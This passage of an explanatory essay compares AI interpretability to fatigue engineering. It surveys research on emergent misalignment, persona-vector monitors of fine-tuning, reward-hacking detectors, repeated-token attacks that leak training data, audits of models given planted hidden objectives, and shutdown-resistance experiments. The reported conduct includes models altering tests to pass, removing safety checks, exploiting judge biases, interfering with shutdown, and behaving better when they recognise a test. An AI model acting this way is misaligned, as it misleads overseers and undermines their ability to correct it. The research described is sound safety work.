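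A small change to the prompt then showed how little they understood about the fix. Aghzal and colleagues took the available actions, which the original prompt gave in JSON, a common data format, and rewrote them as a numbered list. With the same steering, the fix rate fell from 85.4 to 58.1 percent, while the steering still broke 7 percent of valid actions. The probe also became less accurate. The direction apparently reflected the format of the list as well as the tendency to invent actions. Testing the fix only with the original format would not have warned a developer of this, but an explanation of what the direction represents might have.

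### Starting from the errors

Researchers have had more success when they set out to explain a failure from the start. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies the name task early in training, when the Pythia family of models prefers the wrong, repeated name. Ablating attention heads that copy the repeated name shifted the models toward the right one, so these heads had helped cause the error. A study of the fully trained models could easily have missed their role early in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) traces mistakes in counting letters to the last MLP. The models' activations contained information about the correct count, but this MLP lowered the probability of the right answer.

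*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with the web agent. The researchers tested the same Qwen model, among others, on problems that require many steps, such as multiplying long numbers, and found that most mistakes occurred at a few kinds of step. In one 50-step task, 79 percent of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. They collected right and wrong predictions at these points and ablated one attention head at a time.

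A few heads drove the wrong predictions. In the name-recall errors, ablating any one of four heads raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.6 on average. The heads that mattered most for wrong predictions were almost entirely different from those that mattered for right ones. After the ablation, the model relied on nearly the same heads as when it was right without ablation. The correct process was apparently already present, but the heads driving the errors had overridden it.

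Li and colleagues turned this into an automatic correction that ablates a suitable head whenever the model seems uncertain. Average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 41.7 to 48.5 percent. When they told the system exactly where the errors were, it reached 61.3 percent, so a large part of the remaining difficulty was noticing a mistake as it happened. They know which heads to remove but not what those heads do, though they conjecture that the heads follow local patterns that serve as shortcuts.

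Aghzal and colleagues found no comparable heads, and the model's size or design can't explain this because they used the same model as Li and colleagues. A more likely reason is that Li and colleagues could generate as many problems as they wanted, with a known right answer at every step, and compare successes and failures at the same kind of step. Failures on a live website are harder to compare because each involves a different page, task and history.

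## Whether internal measurements can give warning before behavior fails

Crack length is useful because inspectors can measure it while the part still carries its full load. The web-agent probe predicted an invented action moments before the model wrote it, but nothing in the model was building up from one step to the next, as a crack does. A model's weights do change during training, so training is a better place to look for damage that accumulates.

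A fatigue calculation needs five things: a state variable for the damage so far (crack length), a load, a rate law that links the two (Paris's law), a critical value at which the part breaks, and the scatter between parts. Researchers have come closest to finding counterparts to these for emergent misalignment, an AI failure in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly.

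### A narrow lesson that spreads

Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it praised dictators and recommended crimes.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original results, in which the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same vulnerable training code as material for a security course, most of the misbehavior disappeared. The model had apparently learned less from the code itself than from what the code implied about an assistant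 that would supply it without comment.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal change. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

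The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They gave the model 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it answer like a comic villain, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehavior. Among the models compared, the increase in the feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

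Bad advice plausibly strengthens such a feature because fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and bad advice is more probable from a bad character. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model toward the toxic persona without fine-tuning it, the model predicted all the bad-advice datasets better and almost all the good-advice datasets worse. Training on bad advice therefore favors the persona, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

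The misalignment caused by training on insecure code was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps with four examples of secure code each, the model's misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent. The same number of steps with correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, but that repair was less complete than the score indicated. The toxic persona feature had not returned to its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

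Quick repairs can also be misleading when the good and bad answers differ in length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to realign a Qwen model with only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared.

### A rise at 5 percent bad data

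Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were bad for health advice and 75 percent for code. At 5 percent bad examples, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially, while the behavior score was still zero.

This result comes closest to finding a crack before the part breaks. But each proportion of bad data was a separate training run, so the experiment compares different models instead of following one model over time. The model trained on 5 percent bad data had finished training and scored zero on the 44 questions. An alarm would have been right about the dataset, but it would have been right about the model only if the model had some fault that the questions missed.

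The researchers found such a fault in another experiment, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. The model scored zero on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. In further tests, the cheating model was more likely to invent facts, answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools, and remove safety checks.

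The feature stayed nearly inactive in some models that became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned responses after the researchers fine-tuned them on human-written answers. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is probably a separate effect, because it closely tracked the incoherence and the responses were less malicious. If so, low activation of the feature would rule out only one mechanism of misalignment.

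### Directions built from a description

OpenAI's researchers found their feature by examining models that were already misaligned. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced the same year, start from a description of a trait, such as "evil". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can produce the vector automatically from such a description. It collects activations from a model showing the trait and from the same model not showing it, and subtracts the averages:

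v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

To see whether fine-tuning has moved a model toward the trait, researchers measure its average activations h on a fixed set of texts before and after, and calculate

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / ‖v‖

A large positive shift suggests that the trait has become stronger. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes two more uses that Anthropic's researchers proposed. One is to project training data onto the vector to screen out harmful examples before training. The other is to steer the model along the vector during training, which reduces the pressure on it to shift that way. In fatigue terms, the projection would measure the load before training applies it, and the shift would measure the resulting damage.

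In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a shift identifies misaligned models. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every ten training steps. At each checkpoint, their own monitor measured the shift along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, while the model read 115 neutral prompts. A statistical model fitted to runs on four datasets turned the shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They then tested it on three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its answers were misaligned.

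| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed (of 217) | False alarms (of 251 safe checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| One "evil" persona vector | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Training loss (error on the training examples) | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) |

The persona vector rarely missed a dangerous checkpoint but raised false alarms at a quarter of safe checkpoints. The seven directions together did very well at both catching dangerous checkpoints and avoiding false alarms, and far better than the training loss that developers already monitor.

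However, the alarms gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6 percent line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The median lead was zero steps, whereas engineers have about 800,000 cycles left with the 2 mm crack in the earlier example. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes few resources, to decide when to run more resource-intensive behavior tests. But all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so in practice they were early warnings.

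### What is missing from the calculation

The table compares both kinds of measurement with fatigue.

| | Fatigue crack | Toxic persona feature | Persona vectors and similar directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variable | Crack length | Activation of the feature | Shift along one or more directions |
| Load | Stress range | Share of bad examples | Projection of the training data |
| Rate law | Paris's law | None | None |
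| Critical value | Length at which the part breaks | None | Alarm levels fitted to particular models |
| Scatter | Measured for each material | Little known beyond GPT-4o | Misses and false alarms in laboratory runs |

**State variable.** The directions are clearly related to the misbehavior. Nadaf extracted a small group of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning and added them to the model's activations at increasing strength. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four openly available models. Steering with a single feature produced up to 62 percent misaligned answers, more than any of the study's harmful fine-tuning did.

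The directions also seem to last through training. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), they form early in a model's first stage of training, and the early versions can still steer the finished model.

A good state variable should influence the outcome, and two models with the same reading should behave alike, as two cracks with the same ΔK do. Nghiem and colleagues found two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model that had moved almost equally far along the main direction of change, yet 4.0 percent of one version's answers were misaligned, compared with 29.2 percent of the other's. The full set of seven shifts could distinguish them, but no single number did. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that the features that rose most during fine-tuning did not reliably cause the most misalignment in steering experiments.

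The reading can also depend on which texts researchers use to take it. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, the model moved toward their persona direction on one set of texts and slightly away from it on another. On both sets, it still scored higher along that direction than the versions trained on secure code, so comparisons between models were more reliable than the sign of any one reading.

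Training a model to keep its reading low could make the fault worse. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the 32-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent. Steering with random directions did not have this effect.

The share of bad examples in the training data is an easy measure of load, but its effect depends on the type of data and the training method. In OpenAI's experiments, code needed three times the share of bad examples that health advice did to cause misalignment. On identical insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt got 3.4 percent misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3 percent when they updated all the model's weights. Researchers do not yet have a measure that combines the type of data, its share and the training method, as a counterpart to ΔK, the stress intensity range used to predict fatigue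 crack growth.

Nadaf comes closest to a rate law. He used the direction of the first training step to predict how far the model's preference for misaligned answers would later move on each group of questions. His predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual movement, even 375 steps later.

But this mostly identified questions on which training easily shifted the model, whatever the data, and did not identify the more harmful dataset. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and those trained on the same code with an educational framing gave 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The relationship was also about the same at step 20 as at step 375, so it does not describe gradual growth.

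*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), reports a similar forecast: activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterward. Correlations like these can help a developer choose which questions to test, but unlike Paris's law, they don't provide a growth rate that can be summed over training. No one can yet use a persona measurement at step 100 to calculate the step at which a model will start recommending crimes.

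An earlier study reported that the LoRA weights turned sharply in a new direction at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues looked for this signal while alternating good and bad training. They saw one spike around step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in behavior. In later rounds, the weights fluctuated whether the model was getting better or worse.

**Critical value.** The point at which a model counts as misaligned depends on the test, whereas a plate either breaks or holds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets, notes that the misalignment rate varies with the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score at which an answer counts as bad. The original experiment found rates of 20 and 6 percent in the same kind of model, and only the questions differed.

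An alarm level fitted to one model may also be useless on another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor fitted to their smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they refitted it, it missed 16.4 percent of them. Engineers also have to calibrate Paris's law for each material, but they have tables of constants for whole families of steel.

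*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), gives the best idea of how much the failure itself varies. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They fine-tuned each open model twice with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times.

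For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. This twofold difference would not alarm a fatigue engineer, who may start with a scatter factor of three. Knowing whether a given model is susceptible at all is harder. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports no clear relationship with size.

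The internal measurement also varies. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's five LoRA runs, an alarm based on movement toward the persona would have been false, because the chat model trained on insecure code moved about three times as far as its secure-code counterpart, yet both gave misaligned answers 0.12 percent of the time.

Developers can avoid some of these failures without measuring anything inside the model. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93 percent of the coding task by their last safe checkpoint, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In five of seven affected runs, this avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. Stopping early resembles replacing landing gear after a fixed number of landings, though the developer still has to test behavior at several checkpoints to find out when to stop.

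### From laboratory alarms to real training runs

Similar signals may exist for other kinds of misbehavior. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They trained a classifier to tell the activations of models fine-tuned only on reward-hacking examples from those of models fine-tuned only on ordinary ones. They then applied it to models trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 percent reward-hacking examples. The classifier's average score rose with the percentage of reward-hacking examples in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, although in Qwen it leveled off at high percentages.

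This measurement also increases with a known cause, and it works while the model is still writing. But the classifier learned to recognize which training a model had received, so a high score does not by itself show that the model is cheating in a particular answer. Its classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. It scored 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixtures, on a scale that combines misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

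These error rates come from experiments where researchers deliberately caused the misbehavior. In the test of the seven trait directions, 46 percent of the checkpoints were dangerous. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous in a company's ordinary training, a monitor that caught every dangerous checkpoint but also flagged 1 percent of the safe ones would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. The monitor raised no false alarms on the 156 checkpoints from the 12 test runs that stayed safe, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1 percent false alarm rate.

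Companies have a good reason to collect these figures during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a released model may show no visible trace of behavior that was detectable partway through training. It also describes how Anthropic already reviews practice environments before training for any that might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic has not quantified how well its checks work, and they missed some problematic environments.

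## Whether a mechanism holds for new inputs and new models

Engineers value Paris's law because it applies to parts that nobody has tested. A failure physics for AI would likewise have to cover new inputs and new models. Researchers have used an explanation of at least one well-known oddity to find new inputs that cause it.

### Finding new triggers for a known failure

When a user asks a model to repeat one word over and over, some models eventually drift into unrelated text. This is also a security problem, because researchers found in 2023 that ChatGPT could reveal passages from its training data in this way. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the drift to the way a model marks the start of a text.

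In many language models, attention heads put far more weight on the first token than its meaning justifies. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and models need it to write fluently. Yona and colleagues found that the sink forms in two steps. First, attention heads in the first layer mark the first token as different from the rest. Then one or two neurons in an early MLP respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's hidden state, and heads in later layers attend heavily to it.

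The marking is easiest to follow in LLaMA-2, an openly available model from Meta. A head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones, and LLaMA-2's first-layer heads draw mostly on the earlier ones. No tokens come before the first, so a head's output there comes entirely from the first token itself, and this unusual output serves as the mark.

A long run of one word produces nearly the same output, because most of the earlier tokens are copies of the current one. Suppose a head gave equal weight to every token it could draw on. With k other tokens before the run and n repetitions,

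share of the output from other tokens = k / (k + n)

If k is 10, this share falls from a half after 10 repetitions to a tenth after 90. Real heads do not weight tokens equally, but Yona and colleagues proved that in the usual kinds of transformer, the activations at the last word of a run still approach those of the same word standing alone as the run gets longer. The neurons then add their very large values to the repeated words too. When the researchers ablated these neurons in LLaMA-2 and three other models, the values shrank for both the first token and the repeated words.

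The explanation also predicted new triggers. In LLaMA-2, different first-layer heads mark different groups of tokens, so a mixture of tokens from one group should have the same effect as a single repeated token. In the examples Yona and colleagues give, such mixtures produced far larger internal values than ordinary text. A filter that only caught repeated words would have missed them. The researchers did not measure how often the mixtures make a model drift, so they confirmed the predicted internal change but did not establish a failure rate.

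Yona and colleagues also wrote a patch that gives the responsible neuron a normal activation at every position after the first. The patch stopped the drift in their published examples. They ran three patched models on five standard benchmarks, and the scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. They call these changes negligible, though one of the three models, Mistral, did slightly worse on all five benchmarks.

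This explanation resembles a failure physics more closely than most in the field. It describes a process in which the length of the run corresponds to the load, and it includes a critical value, the number of repetitions that creates a false sink. The researchers measured this number in four models and found that it differed about ninefold among them. But the explanation is incomplete. Some words never created a sink in LLaMA-2, the other models' first layers behave differently, and nobody knows why the failure makes a model output memorized text.

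Other researchers have used internal evidence to propose a possible failure before seeing it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, inspected attention patterns in a counting task and used them to construct a "visual illusion" for the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes doing this routinely, with tests tailored to each model and aimed at failures that existing evaluations miss.

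### Checking an answer to an unfamiliar question

Most anomalies have no trigger as simple as a repeated word. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried only to predict whether a model's answer to a given unfamiliar question was right.

Their best method starts from an algorithm that solves the task. In the name task, for instance, the model has to work out whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. Huang and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the activations that carry this position. They looked for directions that, when patched from one prompt into another, change the answer as the algorithm says they should. They could then check a new prompt as follows:

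1. They run the model on the new prompt and note whether it answers with the first or the second name. Suppose it is the first.
2. They copy the activations that carry the position into k other prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.
3. They count how many of those prompts the model now completes with their own first name.

The score is that count divided by k. If the model computed the position in its usual way, the score should be close to 1. If it produced its answer another way, the copied activations should work less reliably, and the answer is suspect. Once researchers have located the right activations, they need no examples of past failures, which helps considerably when failures are rare.

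Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, changing details that should not affect the answer, such as wording or spelling. In one test they changed the language of the names, and the model's accuracy fell from 98 to 83 percent. The table gives the AUC of three methods, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Names in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the position into other prompts | 0.999 | 0.997 |
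| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| A probe at the end of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |

The probe and the confidence score became much less useful when errors became more common, while the performance of the method that used the mechanism hardly changed. That method did best in eight of ten such tests, and its average AUC was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

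The method is less useful when researchers know less about the mechanism. For a benchmark of general-knowledge questions, they could specify only the multiple-choice format, and on familiar questions the method did slightly worse than the model's own confidence (0.785 against 0.810). Someone also has to propose the algorithm, and the search assumes that the relevant activations lie along straight directions.

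In engineering terms, this is an inspection method. A developer can use it to examine an answer the model has already given, with k extra runs, but not to predict which prompts will cause failures.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used the way a model processes ordinary inputs to try to predict how it would respond to a new kind of input.

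Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training examples. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every model scored at least 99 percent on strings like those in training, so testing on such strings could not show which rule a model had learned. The rules disagree about a string such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects because the second closing parenthesis comes before the second opening one.

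In some models, Li and colleagues found attention heads that separated the positions where too many parentheses had closed from the other positions. They guessed that these models had learned to nest. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the disputed strings. However, only 68 percent of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

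On models not used to fit the predictor, predictions from the heads had an AUC of 0.85. Predictions from the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did better, at 0.95. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of settings, predictions from the settings fell to 0.54, about the same as guessing, while predictions from the heads still scored 0.73. Internal evidence therefore helped most with models unlike the earlier ones, which is what a developer with a new model needs, though 0.73 is far from reliable. In a similar experiment with 79 models that turn English statements into questions, predictions from the corresponding head scored 0.76.

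Li and colleagues then ablated the heads to test whether they cause models to follow the nesting rule. Ablating one kind made models follow the rule less, as expected. Ablating the other kind made models follow it more, even though its presence predicted the rule about equally well. These heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. A developer could still use them to predict the rule in models similar to those in the study, but removing them to weaken the rule would strengthen it instead.

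The ablations also point to a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, because a part that seems unimportant on ordinary inputs can matter a great deal on unusual ones. Flattening the attention in every head reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it often had a large effect on the disputed strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

Small models that judge parentheses are very different from commercial ones, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies on training hundreds of models and knowing the candidate rules. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a similar aim that uses strong mathematical models. Given an olympiad problem that a model has solved, entrants predict whether it will still solve altered versions, for example with different numbers. Guessing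 would be right half the time. In the organizers' own trials with a model of 8 billion parameters, a probe was right 58 percent of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence was right 69 percent (±10 points).

### How far a circuit carries from prompt to prompt

A circuit found for one anomalous answer should also cover similar prompts. It should be specific to the anomaly too, because a circuit that the model uses for everything doesn't explain why this answer was anomalous. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both properties in five models of up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, the name task and school science questions.

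For each of 1,000 prompts per task, an automated method ranked the model's parts by importance, and the researchers took the top 10 percent as the circuit for that prompt. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They then calculated two figures:

reuse = share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = (accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by ablating another task's circuit)

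They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the parts, and once with single neurons.

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components carried over well from prompt to prompt, but performance on a task fell almost as much when another task's circuit was ablated as when its own was. The circuits contained mostly the same MLPs. In one Llama model, 17 components were in all six tasks' circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. One of the other three was an attention head that attended mainly to the start of the text, another instance of the attention sink.

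Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one prompt to the next. Some of this variation may be real, since two science questions can require different facts. Sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tried in one model, behaved much like neurons. An investigator who traces an anomaly to neurons or features should therefore expect to repeat much of the work for the next prompt, even a similar one.

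The parts identified also depend on the method. A second automated method showed the same contrast between large and small parts, but it picked largely different heads and MLPs for the same task. On a scale where 0 means no parts in common and 1 means identical circuits, the two methods' circuits for one task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

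A single task may involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task, such as the name task with different sentence structures. A circuit for one variant often failed on another, and in some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's variant. Engineers would call these separate failure mechanisms and choose a damage model for each.

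### The objection from complexity

Some critics would have expected such uneven results. In their AI Frontiers commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a neural network is a complex system, with a huge number of parts and weak connections between them. Scientists seldom explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to steer models, an approach Hendrycks has helped develop.

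Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a good explanation could be short enough to understand. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behavior, a far smaller model could presumably do the same work. A short explanation has to omit something, likely the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They call the overall returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and list several disappointing results. In one, researchers found a convincing meaning for a neuron in the language model BERT, but it disappeared when they switched datasets. In another, Google DeepMind spent months on a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

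The worry about unusual cases is well supported. The published circuits for the name task matched nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but missed most of its mistakes. The argument from size is less of a threat to a failure physics, because developers need to explain only a particular failure, not the whole model. Yona and colleagues' account of repeated words fits in a few paragraphs. It appeared two months before the commentary and is a small counterexample to the claim of almost no returns.

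A steel plate also has a huge number of interacting parts, but engineers predict how long it will last without tracking its atoms. They use a quantity that describes the whole region around the tip of a crack. The comparison with complex systems is therefore an argument about what level to measure at, and doesn't rule out a failure physics. Measurements such as persona vectors, which combine the activity of many neurons, are already close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

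A deeper problem would arise if models relied on concepts that people cannot grasp at any level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts. They use the term explanatory optimism for the conjecture that such concepts do not prevent people from understanding models. The strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters to the behavior of an intelligence such as a neural network, and the weak form that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to intelligences up to some level of complexity, which the paper leaves for others to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the conjecture is true, but they think interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form holds.

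"Most" may be the wrong standard for a failure physics. GPT-2 small makes mistakes on less than 1 percent of prompts in the name task, so someone could understand 99 percent of its behavior there and none of its failures. But the strong form requires more than a developer needs. An alien concept doesn't make a prediction worse if it plays no part in the failure, and in the parentheses experiment, researchers made useful predictions from heads whose role they had not worked out.

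### How a model differs from a metal

Even if people can understand a model's concepts, differences between models and steel affect what they can calculate. One difference is that steel's constants hold from part to part, whereas each new model is in effect a new material. In the experiment with parentheses, an extreme example, changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training data, could change a model's accuracy on the disputed strings by more than 90 percentage points. Li and colleagues expect chance to matter less in larger models, though it does not disappear.

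Developers could recalibrate for each model, as engineers do for each family of steel. One calibration would serve every copy of a released model because the copies all have the same weights, whereas even steel plates from the same batch differ slightly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can also measure a model's activations exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. There is little evidence yet that recalibration works well enough. Nghiem and colleagues' refitted alarm for emergent misalignment still missed about a sixth of the dangerous checkpoints.

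Recalibration is much easier if the form of the law stays the same and only the constants change. For models, this would mean that similar features and circuits recur across models. The evidence for this is mixed. Attention sinks and their neurons appeared in all four models that Yona and colleagues studied, and other researchers have found similar persona features in several models. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), which studies an alternative to the transformer, reports that only 5 percent of features transferred between architectures.

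*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, suggests that whether features recur across models depends on the kind of similarity being measured. The ranking of how much machinery a model shares between languages is the same from model to model, but the amount differs. That resembles a law with a common form and different constants. Comparing models is also difficult because researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder for one model, so its features do not line up with another model's. *SharedSAE* (2026) aims for a common set of features for several models, which would make comparisons easier.

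Unlike physical parts, weights also do not wear out in use, though training can act on them as a load acts on a part. The experiments with persona features support comparing training to a load, but the comparison still lacks a rate law and covers only failures that arise during training.

The variety of inputs is a harder problem. Steel parts also experience endless combinations of loads, but engineers can summarize each cycle with ΔK. Text has no comparable general measure. Huang and colleagues note that the possible inputs for a task usually combine in too many ways for tests to cover. For repeated words, the length of the run works as a single measure, but nobody has found one for inventing facts or flattering users. Without it, a developer cannot measure how far a new prompt is from those already tested.

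People also use models inside larger systems that include search tools, memory and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of the model alone may not account for what such a system does, especially when several models interact.

Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, whereas measuring a steel specimen does not slow its cracking. A relationship that developers measured in tests might therefore fail after release. Recalibrating for each model would not solve this, because the new measurements would have the same flaw. Developers would need an internal measurement that predicts behavior equally well whether or not the model recognizes the test, and none of the prediction studies described here checked for that.

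## What internal evidence has added to investigations of misbehaving models

When a model misbehaves on its own, investigators have no known cause to check their conclusions against, so it is hard to tell whether looking inside the model brought them closer to the right one. Some researchers have therefore planted a fault in a model and asked other people to find it.

### Faults that researchers planted

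In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a version of Claude the hidden goal of getting high scores from the automatic judges used in reinforcement learning. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of these judges, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, so it had learned the general goal as well as the individual habits.

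Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing that it had a hidden goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its responses, did not find it.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and provoked the model into misbehaving. Because they had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed. The data also contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited, and ordinary training data seldom describe a model's flaws so plainly.

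*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools more directly. Its 56 models cover 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that had another language model write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent reach the right answer. Investigators who can question a model freely may therefore gain little from internal tools, at least for faults that show up in its answers.

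### Shutdown resistance and an ambiguous instruction

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that several models, while solving a series of math problems, interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined the case in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its assigned problems, and the instructions did not specify whether finishing or shutting down took priority. When the researchers added that shutting down took priority, the model stopped interfering, and the same change worked on OpenAI models.

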